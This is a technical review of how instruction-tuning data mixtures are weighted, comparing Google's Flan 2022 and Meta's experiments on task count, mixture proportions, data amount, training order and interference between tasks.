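These drops are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. The zero-shot score on stereotype detection varied by more than ten points in the test of size caps, which added no dialogue. The baseline also had the highest average in that test, and its 17.2 was the best word-analogy score, so even a repeat run without dialogue might well have scored lower. But Iyer and colleagues read the answers of the model trained with dialogue and found that it followed the required format less well, which is a more direct sign of harm.

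The format of the dialogue data may have caused the problem, because the model learned to predict whole conversations with no instruction at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about the usual chat data for instruction tuning, in which a user makes a request and an assistant responds.

### How Google used leave-one-out tests

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) explain how Google weighted Flan 2022. Using a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, they first gave equal weight to six sources: Flan 2021, Super-NaturalInstructions, the part of P3 that Flan 2021 did not already contain, chain-of-thought data (answers with step-by-step explanations), dialogue, and program synthesis (writing code). They then retrained the model six times, leaving out a different source each time.

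In the table, the held-in score averages eight question-answering and inference tasks, and the chain-of-thought score averages five datasets that require step-by-step explanations.

| Training mixture | Held-in | Chain-of-thought | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sources, equal weights | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Without Flan 2021 | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Without P3 | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Without Super-NaturalInstructions | 65.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
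| Without chain-of-thought data | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Without program synthesis | 66.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| Without dialogue | 65.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
| All six sources, final weights | 66.4 | 40.1 | 48.1 |

Longpre and colleagues ranked the sources by their effect on MMLU, with P3 and Flan 2021 at the top, then Super-NaturalInstructions and chain-of-thought data, and finally dialogue and program synthesis. The scores only partly support this order. Removing any one of Super-NaturalInstructions, chain-of-thought data or program synthesis lowered MMLU by the same 0.5 points, so the MMLU scores alone don't justify ranking program synthesis below the other two.

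The ranking also depends on the measure. Removing the chain-of-thought data barely changed the MMLU score but lowered the chain-of-thought score by more than 12 points. Removing Flan 2021 lowered the held-in score by almost ten points, at least partly because most of the held-in tasks come from datasets in that collection.

Longpre and colleagues write that the test results narrowed the range of weights worth considering, and that they "used our practitioner's intuition from there" to choose the final weights. They call this simple but effective, and say it leaves plenty of room for more sophisticated methods. They don't say which other weights they considered or how they got from the ranking to particular percentages.

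Compared with equal weights, the final weights raised the held-in score by 1.5 points and MMLU by 0.8, but lowered the chain-of-thought score by 1.3. Balancing the mixture helped more in another of the paper's experiments, which used a different set-up. In a blog post about the work, *The Flan Collection*, Longpre and Roberts (2023) list balancing among several techniques that are cheap and easy to implement. That is true of applying known weights, but finding them requires training runs, and this table alone took eight.

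### Two sets of weights for nearly the same tasks

The two teams had very similar material, as Longpre and colleagues estimate that Flan 2022 contains about 94% of the tasks in Meta's collection. The table compares the teams' final weights and includes a different set of weights that Renduchintala and colleagues attribute to Google. Meta's figures are shares of its seven main sources, before it added pretraining text and reasoning data.

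| Source | Google, from Longpre and colleagues | Google, from Renduchintala and colleagues | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | 46%, including dialogue and program synthesis | 40% | 20% |
| P3 | 28% | 32% | 45% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Chain-of-thought or reasoning | Not listed | 5% | 1%, added separately |
| Dialogue | Counted with Flan 2021 | 3% | None |
| Four smaller sources | Not listed | Not listed | 10% |

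Google and Meta both gave Super-NaturalInstructions a quarter of the mixture, far below its share of the tasks. But Google gave its largest weight to Flan 2021 and Meta gave its largest to P3, and their weights for Flan 2021 differ by more than a factor of two. Longpre and colleagues still say that the two recipes emphasise similar sources.

Part of this difference may come from how the teams sorted their data. Google removed from P3 the datasets that Flan 2021 already contained, while Meta left some of them, such as the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, in its versions of both Flan and PromptSource. Some of what Google counted as Flan 2021 would therefore count as P3 at Meta. The combined shares of the two sources are much closer, at 74% for Google and 65% for Meta. Google's 46% also includes dialogue and program synthesis, so the share of Flan 2021 alone must be lower.

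The teams also had different aims. Google ranked sources by MMLU, while Meta averaged over many tests, including MMLU. Google's weights don't strictly follow its ranking, though. Removing P3 hurt MMLU more than removing Flan 2021 did, but Flan 2021 and the tasks grouped with it got the larger weight. Super-NaturalInstructions got 25% even though removing it lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points and slightly improved the other two scores. The team doesn't give a reason, but may have valued the dataset's variety, since it supplies most of the tasks in the collection.

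Neither team reports training a model with the other's mixture weights, and comparing their finished models doesn't show which weights were better. Google's 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3 on zero-shot MMLU, slightly above the 49.1 of Meta's 175-billion-parameter model. But Google started from T5, which had trained on about a trillion tokens, and Meta from OPT, which had trained on 180 billion. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the wording and format of the prompts account for more of the gap than the choice of tasks.

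The two versions of Google's weights are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because they use different categories. Longpre and colleagues count dialogue together with Flan 2021, but the released data have a separate dialogue source. The same five sources that Renduchintala and colleagues list also appear in *Orca* (2023), a paper on a model trained with prompts from the collection, and in *The WHOLE FLAN Collection!*, OpenOrca's public copy of the data.

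Regrouping cannot explain all the differences. Adding 3% for dialogue to 40% for Flan 2021 gives 43%, not 46%, and the weights for P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions also differ. Longpre and colleagues say their experiments used a slightly earlier version of the collection than the one they released, but the only changes they describe are small improvements to the prompt templates. The team may have revised the weights for the release. Renduchintala and colleagues use 40/32/20/5/3 when they compare their method with Google's hand-set weights, so they may not be testing the mixture that Google used in its own experiments.

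The weights in both versions are far from proportional to dataset size. *Orca* counts 85.7 million P3 examples in the released collection and about 150,000 chain-of-thought examples. Sampling by size would give P3 more than 570 times the weight of the chain-of-thought data, but the weights of 32% for P3 and 5% for chain-of-thought give it only about six times as much.

### What these procedures can and cannot reveal

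A leave-one-out test measures the effect of removing a source, but not how large its share should be. With six equally weighted sources, each has a share of 16.7%. Removing one raises the other five to 20% each if the training budget stays the same. The test therefore compares only 0% and 16.7% for the removed source, and its best share could be 2%, 10% or 40%.

A data source can be essential and still need only a small share of the mixture. Google's test suggests that models need chain-of-thought data to give step-by-step answers, but Meta tried several shares of reasoning data and found that 1% worked as well as 4%.

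Leave-one-out tests can also undervalue sources that overlap. If the model learns much the same thing from two sources, removing either one does little harm, so both look unimportant, even though removing both might do serious damage. Google reduced this problem by removing the Flan 2021 datasets from P3, but it did not test removing two sources at once.

Meta's method avoids some of these difficulties because it tests complete mixtures, so the scores reflect any effects that sources have on each other. But it can only find the best of the mixtures it tests. Seven weights that sum to 100% leave six numbers to choose, and trying three values for each would take 729 training runs. Meta tried ten mixtures, and seven had Super-NaturalInstructions at 25%. None had it between 40% and 71%, so a better weight could lie in that range.

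It is also hard to tell which weight change caused which score change, because most of the mixtures differ in several weights at once. One pair allows a cleaner comparison, since going from 3/3/35/25/25/7/2 to 3/3/25/25/35/7/2 only moves 10% of the mixture from Flan to PromptSource. The zero-shot score on COPA rose from 81.2 to 91.2, but the five-shot score fell from 83.2 to 80.4, so even here a developer could not say with confidence whether the change was an improvement.

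Testing several shares of a source, as Meta did with reasoning data and pretraining text, is the most direct way to find out how much of it to use, but the best share may depend on the rest of the mixture. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied each choice separately and that adding reasoning data, for instance, might change the best weights for the other sources. They also warn that larger models might not show the same trends, though they used the weights chosen on the 30-billion-parameter model to train the 175-billion-parameter one.

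## Do the proportions matter as much as the number of tasks?

The proportions of a mixture appear to matter as much as the number of tasks only when the mixture already has about a thousand tasks, though papers on instruction tuning often make the claim without that limit. In the one large study that measured both on the same model, going from 16 tasks to about a thousand raised scores far more than any change of weights did. Beyond that, adding tasks made little difference, and the choice of weights mattered at least as much.

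### Where the claim comes from

The claim goes back to Longpre and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that larger models and more tasks both help, but that "the mixture weighting deserves as much attention". This is advice about where to put effort, and it could be good even if the weights mattered less than the number of tasks, because changing weights takes less work than collecting hundreds of new tasks. The judgement also rests on separate experiments, none of which varied both the number of tasks and the weights. One varied the model size and the number of tasks, another left out one source at a time, and a third removed the balancing of the mixture.

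Later papers stated the claim more strongly. Renduchintala and colleagues write that Longpre's team and Iyer's team at Meta "have shown" that proportions merit as much attention as the number of tasks, although the earlier papers only suggested this. Iyer's team tested both factors, but one at a time. In 2025, *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* went further, asserting that small changes in composition cause large swings in accuracy. It cites RegMix, which studied mixtures for pretraining, not instruction tuning. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) dropped that assertion from the introduction when they revised the paper as *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*.

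### What adding tasks does

Wei and colleagues held out three kinds of task for testing (inference between sentences, commonsense reasoning, and factual questions with no source text) and trained FLAN on between one and seven other task clusters, adding those with the most datasets first. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis and had not levelled off at seven.

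A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of tasks. The team trained on one dataset from each of the seven clusters, then on up to four from each. Their size cap gave most datasets about the same weight, so the balance between clusters changed fairly little. Average scores rose by almost 10%, but part of the gain may have come from less repetition, because the larger mixture also had more distinct examples. With one dataset per cluster, the model had at most 210,000 examples for about 246 million tokens of training, so it probably saw each one several times.

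Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on their whole collection of 1,836. Every selection included the eight held-in tasks. MMLU scores rose log-linearly, so each doubling of the number of tasks added roughly the same number of points. Only the smallest model scored higher on MMLU with a subset of the tasks than with all of them. Scores on the held-in tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, though larger models peaked later and lost less.

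Longpre and colleagues warn that this analysis treats all tasks as equal. About 1,550 of the tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, so a random selection consists mostly of those, and they suspect that too many tasks from one source bring little benefit. They also tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on single collections and tested it on zero-shot MMLU. It scored 35.6 with Super-NaturalInstructions (about 1,600 tasks), 41.4 with Flan 2021 (62 tasks), and 46.1 with P3, which they also count as 62 tasks. The collections differ in format and content too, but having 26 times as many tasks clearly did not make up for those differences.

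Meta's test used a 30-billion-parameter model. Iyer and colleagues drew random sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, each containing the smaller ones, and compared them with the full set of 1,531. Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the five-shot score.

| Training tasks | Average of all tests | MMLU | Toxicity detection | Question answering, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.7 / 46.8 | 25.4 / 27.6 | 10.8 / 56.4 | 86.8 / 84.3 |
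| 64 | 33.4 / 50.0 | 26.4 / 26.7 | 36.3 / 57.0 | 87.7 / 85.9 |
| 256 | 37.7 / 50.7 | 27.2 / 25.2 | 47.3 / 54.0 | 87.2 / 85.2 |
| 1,024 | 44.5 / 56.9 | 38.5 / 34.5 | 59.6 / 65.2 | 87.2 / 84.9 |
| 1,531 | 44.7 / 56.0 | 39.3 / 36.0 | 61.6 / 66.9 | 86.4 / 81.5 |

Some of the zero-shot gain probably comes from learning what an answer should look like. With 16 training tasks, the model scored 10.8 on toxicity detection with no worked examples in the prompt and 56.4 with five. Five examples can hardly teach a model what toxic language is, but they show it the expected form of the answer.

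The MMLU score stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing until the model was trained on 256 tasks, then rose by 11 points, unlike the steady pattern that Longpre and colleagues found. The team drew only one set of tasks at each size, so the jump may be due to particular tasks added in the larger set rather than the number of tasks.

The team also varied the number of task categories. Training on the four largest categories, which already contain 673 tasks, gave averages of 42.2 zero-shot and 56.9 five-shot. Training on all 93 categories gave 44.7 and 56.0, so wider coverage helped only when the prompt had no examples.

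In the same team's test of ten mixtures, the plain averages differed by at most 1.7 points. Increasing the number of tasks from 16 to 1,531 raised the average by 16 points zero-shot and 9 five-shot. But going from 1,024 to 1,531 raised it by only 0.2 points zero-shot and lowered it by 0.9 five-shot, and both changes are smaller than the spread between mixtures. The comparison is rough, because the mixture test used twice as many training steps and averaged its scores differently. It also depends on the range each test covered, since the number of tasks varied almost a hundredfold while nine of the ten mixtures were fairly similar to one another.

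### What removing the balance does

The strongest evidence that proportions matter comes from an experiment in which Longpre and colleagues removed one part of their training recipe at a time: mixture balancing, chain-of-thought data, few-shot templates (prompts that contain worked examples) or input inversion. Input inversion swaps an example's input and output, so the model might receive an answer and have to write the question. Each cell gives the zero-shot score and then the few-shot score. The last column is for BBH with prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

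| Recipe | Held-in | Chain-of-thought | MMLU | BBH | BBH, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| No mixture balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| No input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
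| No few-shot templates | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 18.6 / 23.3 |

Removing balancing lowered all ten scores. MMLU fell by 4.9 points zero-shot and 6.6 few-shot, and zero-shot BBH fell by 11.1, more than it fell when any other part of the recipe was removed. Other parts mattered more for MMLU, though. Removing input inversion lowered it by 8.6 points zero-shot and 11.2 few-shot, and removing the few-shot templates lowered its few-shot score by 13.7.

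The inversion result bears on the number of tasks because writing a question for a given answer is in effect a new task. Removing the inverted examples hurt MMLU more than removing the balancing did, and hurt zero-shot BBH less. This is loosely consistent with the claim that the number of tasks and their proportions matter equally. But where the team added inversions itself, it mixed in three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones, so removing them also changed the proportions.

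In the last column, each of the four removals lowered the zero-shot score from 33.9 to between 13.8 and 18.6. It would be odd for four such different changes to do nearly the same damage, so these results call for caution. Perhaps the methods only work together, or perhaps the complete model had some other advantage. Longpre and colleagues identify it as Flan-T5 XL, part of a publicly available family of models. If they tested the public version instead of training a new one under the same conditions as the other four, the difference in training would account for part of every drop.

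### Why the Flan results disagree

The same paper's leave-one-out experiment gives a much smaller estimate of the benefit from balancing the mixture. The final hand-set weights beat equal weights by 0.8 points on MMLU and 1.5 on held-in tasks, but scored 1.3 points lower on chain-of-thought tasks. The estimated gain on MMLU is therefore either less than one point or about five to seven, depending on the experiment.

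The two experiments must have differed in some other way, because their scores for the balanced mixture do not match. The complete recipe in the table above scored about eight points higher on held-in tasks, two to four points higher on MMLU, and four to six points lower on chain-of-thought than the final weights did in the leave-one-out experiment. Longer training alone would be unlikely to raise some scores and lower others.

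The paper's appendix does not resolve this. It refers to an earlier paper for most of the set-up and does not say what weights the model without balancing used, how long the leave-one-out models trained, or whether their scores are zero-shot or few-shot.

Equal weights give chain-of-thought data a sixth of the mixture, and they produced a higher score on chain-of-thought tasks than the final weights did. If removing balancing from the complete recipe had meant giving the sources equal weights, we would therefore expect that score to rise, but it fell from 35.8 to 32.3. Removing balancing may have meant sampling by dataset size, which would leave very little room for the small chain-of-thought source.

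In that case both results could be right. Sampling by size would lower the score by about five points compared with the hand-set weights, while equal weights for the six sources would lower it by less than one. A developer would then gain much more from avoiding a bad default than from refining a reasonable one. This is a guess, and the published details are not enough to confirm it.

### Why the two factors are hard to separate

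At a fixed budget, nobody can add a task without changing the weights of the others. If the new tasks take a share a of the mixture, each existing weight wᵢ becomes

(1 − a) × wᵢ.

With equal weights, going from 16 tasks to 1,024 cuts each original task's share from 6.25% to about 0.1%. A researcher could keep the number of examples per task constant, but the training budget would then grow 64-fold, and any improvement might come from longer training. The budget equals the number of tasks times the average number of examples per task, so changing one of the three forces a change in another.

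All of Meta's task-count experiments ran for 2,000 steps, or about a billion tokens, so adding tasks reduced the average amount of data from each. The average task supplied about 65 million tokens in the smallest mixture and less than 0.7 million in the largest. Zero-shot scores on question-answering tasks in the mixture barely changed, which suggests that a 30-billion-parameter model needs only a small amount of such data.

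In the T5 experiments, the eight held-in tasks made up all of the eight-task mixture. With equal weights, they would make up 4% of a 200-task mixture and 0.4% of a 1,836-task mixture. Held-in scores may therefore have declined beyond 200 tasks because the held-in tasks got too little data, not because the new tasks interfered with them. How much data a task has may matter more than the task's share of the mixture, but that needs separate evidence.

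The number of tasks is also partly a matter of definition, since removing a task is the same as setting its weight to zero, and a task with a tiny weight is nearly absent. One common way to allow for this is to calculate an effective number of tasks,

1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²).

When k tasks have equal weights, the effective number of tasks is k. But if one of 1,840 tasks takes half of the mixture and the others split the rest equally, the effective number is only 4. Describing this mixture as having 1,840 tasks is correct, but it leaves out that half of the training is on a single task.

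### Experiments that vary both

Renduchintala and colleagues came closest to testing the number of tasks and their proportions together, in a grid of experiments on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They combined nine task counts, from 8 to 1,840, with five budgets, from 25,000 to 400,000 examples, and three ways of setting the weights. These were size-proportional sampling, equal mixing and their own method, SMART, which favours tasks representative of the whole collection.

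With size-proportional sampling and equal mixing, scores kept rising as tasks were added, but more and more slowly. With SMART, they peaked at around 16 tasks and then declined slightly. Renduchintala and colleagues conclude that the benefit of more tasks depends on the order in which developers add them. If the most useful tasks come first, later ones mostly take up budget.

In the SMART experiments, training on 200,000 examples from 16 tasks gave close to 97% of the score that the model reached with the full collection of 17.6 million examples. With 200,000 examples spread over all 1,840 tasks, SMART reached 95% and equal mixing 90%. In absolute terms, cutting the number of tasks from 1,840 to 16 changed the score by about one point, while the choice between SMART and equal mixing changed it by almost three.

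That seems to favour proportions over task count, but SMART also selects which tasks to keep and which examples to take from each, so the three points are not due to the weights alone. The 16-task mixture also averaged 12,500 examples per task, compared with 109 when all 1,840 tasks shared the budget.

The 97% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because much weaker mixtures score fairly high on the same scale. Just 25,000 examples sampled in proportion to dataset size reached 78% of the full score. The researchers found the peak at 16 tasks using MMLU and BBH, the same benchmarks they used to report it. They acknowledge that SMART gives no way to find the best number of tasks in advance, and that it may depend on the model, the budget and the data.

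More recent studies mostly vary either one factor or several at once. Kadasi and colleagues varied only the weights. They fixed the token budget and trained every model on the same 20 task types, the largest of the 76 available, so their experiment cannot show whether the number of tasks matters.

Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *SUPERNOVA*, varied the number and choice of tasks, but they used reinforcement learning rather than instruction tuning. A 600-million-parameter model generated answers, and a program rewarded the correct ones. They first trained the model on each of 83 tasks separately. The share of test problems it solved at least once in eight attempts ranged from 13.9% to 21.5%, depending on the training task.

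They then built mixtures in two ways, with the same amount of computation for each. In the first, they ranked the training tasks by average effect on the test and took the best N. In the second, they took the best N for each of the test's 23 parts and pooled them.

| N | Best N overall | Best N for each part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 22.8% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 18.0% |
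| 16 | 18.3% | 20.2% |

Both columns peak at N = 2, but in one of them that setting uses many more than two tasks. Taking the best two for each of 23 parts can select up to 46 tasks, and the final SUPERNOVA dataset, which follows this rule, has 31. A mixture of two tasks scored 21.7% and a much larger one scored 22.8%, while several mixtures of intermediate size did worse than the best single task. Which tasks Suvarna and colleagues included therefore seems to have mattered more than how many. The evidence is limited because they chose the tasks and compared the mixtures on the same small test.

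Chanda and colleagues choose the tasks and their weights together, from a pool of 309. They train models on single tasks and measure how well each model predicts the responses in other tasks, which gives an affinity Sᵢⱼ for every pair. With Sᵢ for a task's total affinity to the pool, they look for the weights that maximise

ρ × Σᵢ Sᵢwᵢ − ½ × Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ.

The first part rewards tasks that are related to many others, the second penalises putting weight on pairs of similar tasks, and ρ sets the balance between them. Any task can end up with a weight of zero, so the calculation also determines how many tasks are used.

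That number depends heavily on a penalty added to the calculation. Without it, the calculation gave all the weight to a single task. Chanda and colleagues therefore penalize the sum of the squared weights, partly to make the problem easier to solve. This sum is the inverse of the effective number of tasks, so a larger penalty spreads the weight more evenly over more tasks. They report that the resulting mixture beats simpler rules on three model families and at several budgets. Because the method drops some tasks and reweights the rest in the same step, the results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

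## Is it the ratio or the amount of data that matters, and how do tasks affect one another?

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* that the amount of data for each task affects performance much more than the ratio between tasks. This is the main published challenge to the importance of mixture weights. Their experiments support the finding when a developer can add data freely. With a fixed training budget, however, a task's weight determines its amount of data, so the same results show that weights matter a good deal.

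### Mixing when data is scarce or plentiful

Dong and colleagues used three datasets: 110,142 worked solutions to about 7,500 school mathematics problems, 20,022 programming examples, and ShareGPT, which has 86,060 examples of general chat with ChatGPT and other chatbots. They tuned models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters from LLaMA, an early Meta series. They trained on each dataset separately, using all of it, a quarter, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256, and made three passes over the data each time. They also trained on the same fractions of all three datasets together.

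They tested mathematics with GSM8K, coding with the 164 problems of HumanEval, and general ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores conversations out of ten. The table shows most of the results for the largest model. Each cell gives the score after training on the relevant dataset alone, then the score after training on all three.

| Fraction of each dataset | Mathematics | Coding | General ability |
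|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 29.2 / 36.5 | 14.0 / 17.7 | 2.3 / 4.6 |
| 1/64 | 44.6 / 46.7 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 6.0 / 5.7 |
| 1/16 | 54.6 / 53.3 | 22.0 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 6.3 |
| All | 57.9 / 56.7 | 26.8 / 18.9 | 6.6 / 6.1 |

When models were trained on one dataset at a time, mathematics and coding kept improving as the data grew. General ability rose from 2.3 to 6.0 as the number of chat examples increased from 336 to 1,344, but the remaining 85,000 examples added only 0.6. Coding improved much less regularly in the two smaller models.

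Mixing raised all three scores at the smallest size and lowered all three at the largest. Dong and colleagues attribute the gains to the diversity of the data, but longer training may explain part of them. The smallest coding set has 78 examples, while the smallest mixture has 844. Both models made three passes over their data, so the mixed model trained on almost eleven times as many examples as the coding model.

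Mixing plentiful data lowered mathematics scores by less than two points at every model size. In coding, the 33-billion-parameter model lost about eight points, or 13 problems, and it did better with a sixteenth of the mixed data than with all of it. But the paper contains two sets of coding scores for the 13-billion-parameter model. Mixing lowers the score from 18.4 to 17.1 in one set and raises it from 17.1 to 19.5 in the other.

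### Varying the ratio while the amount stays fixed

To separate the effect of ratio from that of amount, Dong and colleagues kept all of the chat data and varied the amount of mathematics and code, then did the reverse. The table combines these runs with the earlier ones for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the GSM8K score, followed by the share of training examples that were mathematics.

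| Mathematics examples | Mathematics only | Same fraction of all three datasets | All of the chat data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 12.7 (100%) | 14.8 (51%) | 16.5 (0.5%) |
| 1,720 | 22.7 (100%) | 25.8 (51%) | 25.2 (2%) |
| 6,883 | 35.9 (100%) | 33.0 (51%) | 33.2 (7%) |
| 27,535 | 43.4 (100%) | 42.0 (51%) | 41.3 (23%) |
| 110,142 | 49.1 (100%) | 47.5 (51%) | 47.5 (51%) |

Within each row, the amount of mathematics data stays the same while its share changes by a factor of up to 200, and the score changes by at most four points. Within each column, the score rises by more than 30 points as the amount grows, even in the middle column, where the share stays at 51%.

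General ability followed the same pattern. The team kept all of the chat data while removing mathematics and code, which raised chat's share of the mixture from 40% to over 99%, but the MT-Bench score stayed between 5.76 and 5.84.

The coding results are harder to interpret. In another test, Dong and colleagues replaced 312 coding examples with 1,720, so that the mixture had equal numbers of all three kinds of example. Code's share rose from 9% to 33%, yet the HumanEval score fell from 14.6 to 13.5. Neither the amount nor the ratio explains that drop. It may be noise, because they trained what appears to be the original mixture twice and got HumanEval scores of 14.6 and 12.2.

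### Why a fixed budget changes the answer

A task's amount of data, aᵢ, is its weight wᵢ times the budget B. A developer who can change B can keep the amount of mathematics data the same and lower its share by adding chat data. With a fixed budget, setting the share of mathematics also sets its amount, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two matters more.

Two of Dong and colleagues' mixtures are similar in size and show how much the proportions of mathematics and chat can matter. The first had 118,600 examples, 23% mathematics and 73% chat. The second had 135,542 examples, 81% mathematics and 4% chat. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 on GSM8K with the first mixture and 48.0 with the second, while its MT-Bench score fell from 5.81 to 5.27. The difference in total size is too small to explain much of these changes.

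The scaling curves also suggest how to set weights. If each task's score depended only on its own amount of data, a developer should move examples from tasks with flat curves to tasks with steep ones until one more example was worth the same everywhere. Suppose the value of task i's score grows as cᵢ × log(aᵢ), where cᵢ reflects both the steepness of the curve and how much the developer cares about the task. The best weight is then

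wᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₖ),

which, unlike a size-proportional weight, does not depend on the size of the dataset, provided that there are enough examples.

Tasks affect one another, but proportions alone can still predict loss well. *Aioli* (2024) reports training on 50 random sets of proportions for a group of instruction tasks. A log-linear formula based only on the proportions explained an average of 89% of the variation in loss.

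*Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) tested 51 mixtures of programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. It used a few seed instructions to extract examples of each task automatically from unlabelled instruction data. Mixtures of one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and mixtures of three worked best with larger ones. Dong and colleagues had earlier found that mixing helps most when data is scarce. The distinction between fixed and free budgets may also explain this apparent conflict.

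Dong and colleagues added the other datasets to the original one, so mixing did not reduce the number of original examples. *A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) describes Jung and Jung's design as training on every subset of the five tasks at four budgets. If the budget is fixed and small, adding a second task halves the number of examples of the first, and the model may then have too few of either. With a larger budget, each task can lose some examples with little harm.

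### Order can matter too

Mixture weights describe what a model trains on, but not in what order. Dong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code first, then on chat. It scored 32.6 on GSM8K, compared with 47.5 when it trained on everything together, because it lost much of its mathematical ability during the second stage.

They then added 1/256 of the mathematics and code data, from datasets the model had already trained on, to the second stage. This was about 500 examples, or 0.6% of that stage. The GSM8K score rose to 41.9, and three different random selections gave almost the same result. The MT-Bench score was 6.08, better than the 5.76 from training on everything at once. So adding a very small share of old data to the second stage can prevent a lot of forgetting.

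Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, confirmed that training in stages can be harmful, using a newer 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model scored 31% on logic puzzles before tuning, 9% after supervised training on four subjects one at a time, and 34% after training on all four together.

### No single dataset is best at everything

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of 12 public instruction datasets and on two combinations. The table shows some of the results. TyDiQA tests question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. "Combined" pools seven datasets, including every one in the table except Super-NaturalInstructions.

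| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | Coding | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Flan 2022 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
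| Combined | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Five training sets, counting the combination of datasets, each had the best score on at least one of the six tests. The combination had the highest average, at 45.2, ahead of ShareGPT at 42.0. But a smaller combination, made only of datasets written by people, averaged 39.2, below ShareGPT alone.

This experiment shows the value of combining datasets but does not compare different mixture weights. The team concatenated the datasets, which amounts to sampling each in proportion to its size, and left other weightings to future work. The datasets ranged from about 15,000 to 210,000 examples, so some of the differences between them may come from size.

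The AlpacaEval scores show that ratio can matter even when the amount stays the same. The combined pool has as many ShareGPT examples as ShareGPT alone, but they make up only about a third of it, and the model trained on it scored 56.5 instead of 70.5. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, adding mathematics and code to the same kind of chat data barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's general ability. So whether extra data is harmless seems to depend on the kind of data.

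These models are now old, but newer experiments confirm that training on one kind of data often harms other abilities. When Zhu and colleagues tuned their model on mathematics alone, its mathematics score rose from 82.0% to 84.4%, but its scores fell from 31% to 15% in logic and from 34.9% to 28.0% in science. Training on all four subjects together improved every score, though only the gain in science clearly exceeded the margin of error.

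### Which tasks help or harm which

Jung and Jung found that programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered. Such results are useful warnings, but the first task in a pair does not always affect the second in the same way that the second affects the first.

Siboni and Rostami used 751 training runs to estimate how much training on one kind of task helps or hurts performance on others. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight kinds of task, so all the tasks covered similar subject matter. These included definitions, critiques of research methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among its tasks, and the model was then tested on kinds of task left out of its training.

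With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, replacing an average training task with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, but adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The effect of one task on another differed reliably from the reverse effect in 14 of the 28 pairs of tasks, and the two effects had clearly opposite signs in three pairs.

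A single harmful task could cancel most of the benefit from the others. Without tuning, the model answered 20% of multi-hop questions correctly. Training on equal amounts of the seven other tasks raised this only to 22%, but dropping three of the seven tasks, including critiques, raised it to 34%. Critiques were also the most harmful task for multi-hop questions in a Mistral model, lowering accuracy by almost ten points relative to an average task.

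Dropping three of seven tasks also gives each remaining task 1,500 examples instead of about 860, so the gain might come partly from the amount of data. Siboni and Rostami acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate this effect from that of the choice of tasks. They also tried choosing the three tasks that most resembled the target. Those mixtures did 3 to 10 points worse than the ones chosen by measured effects, despite having at least as many examples per task, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

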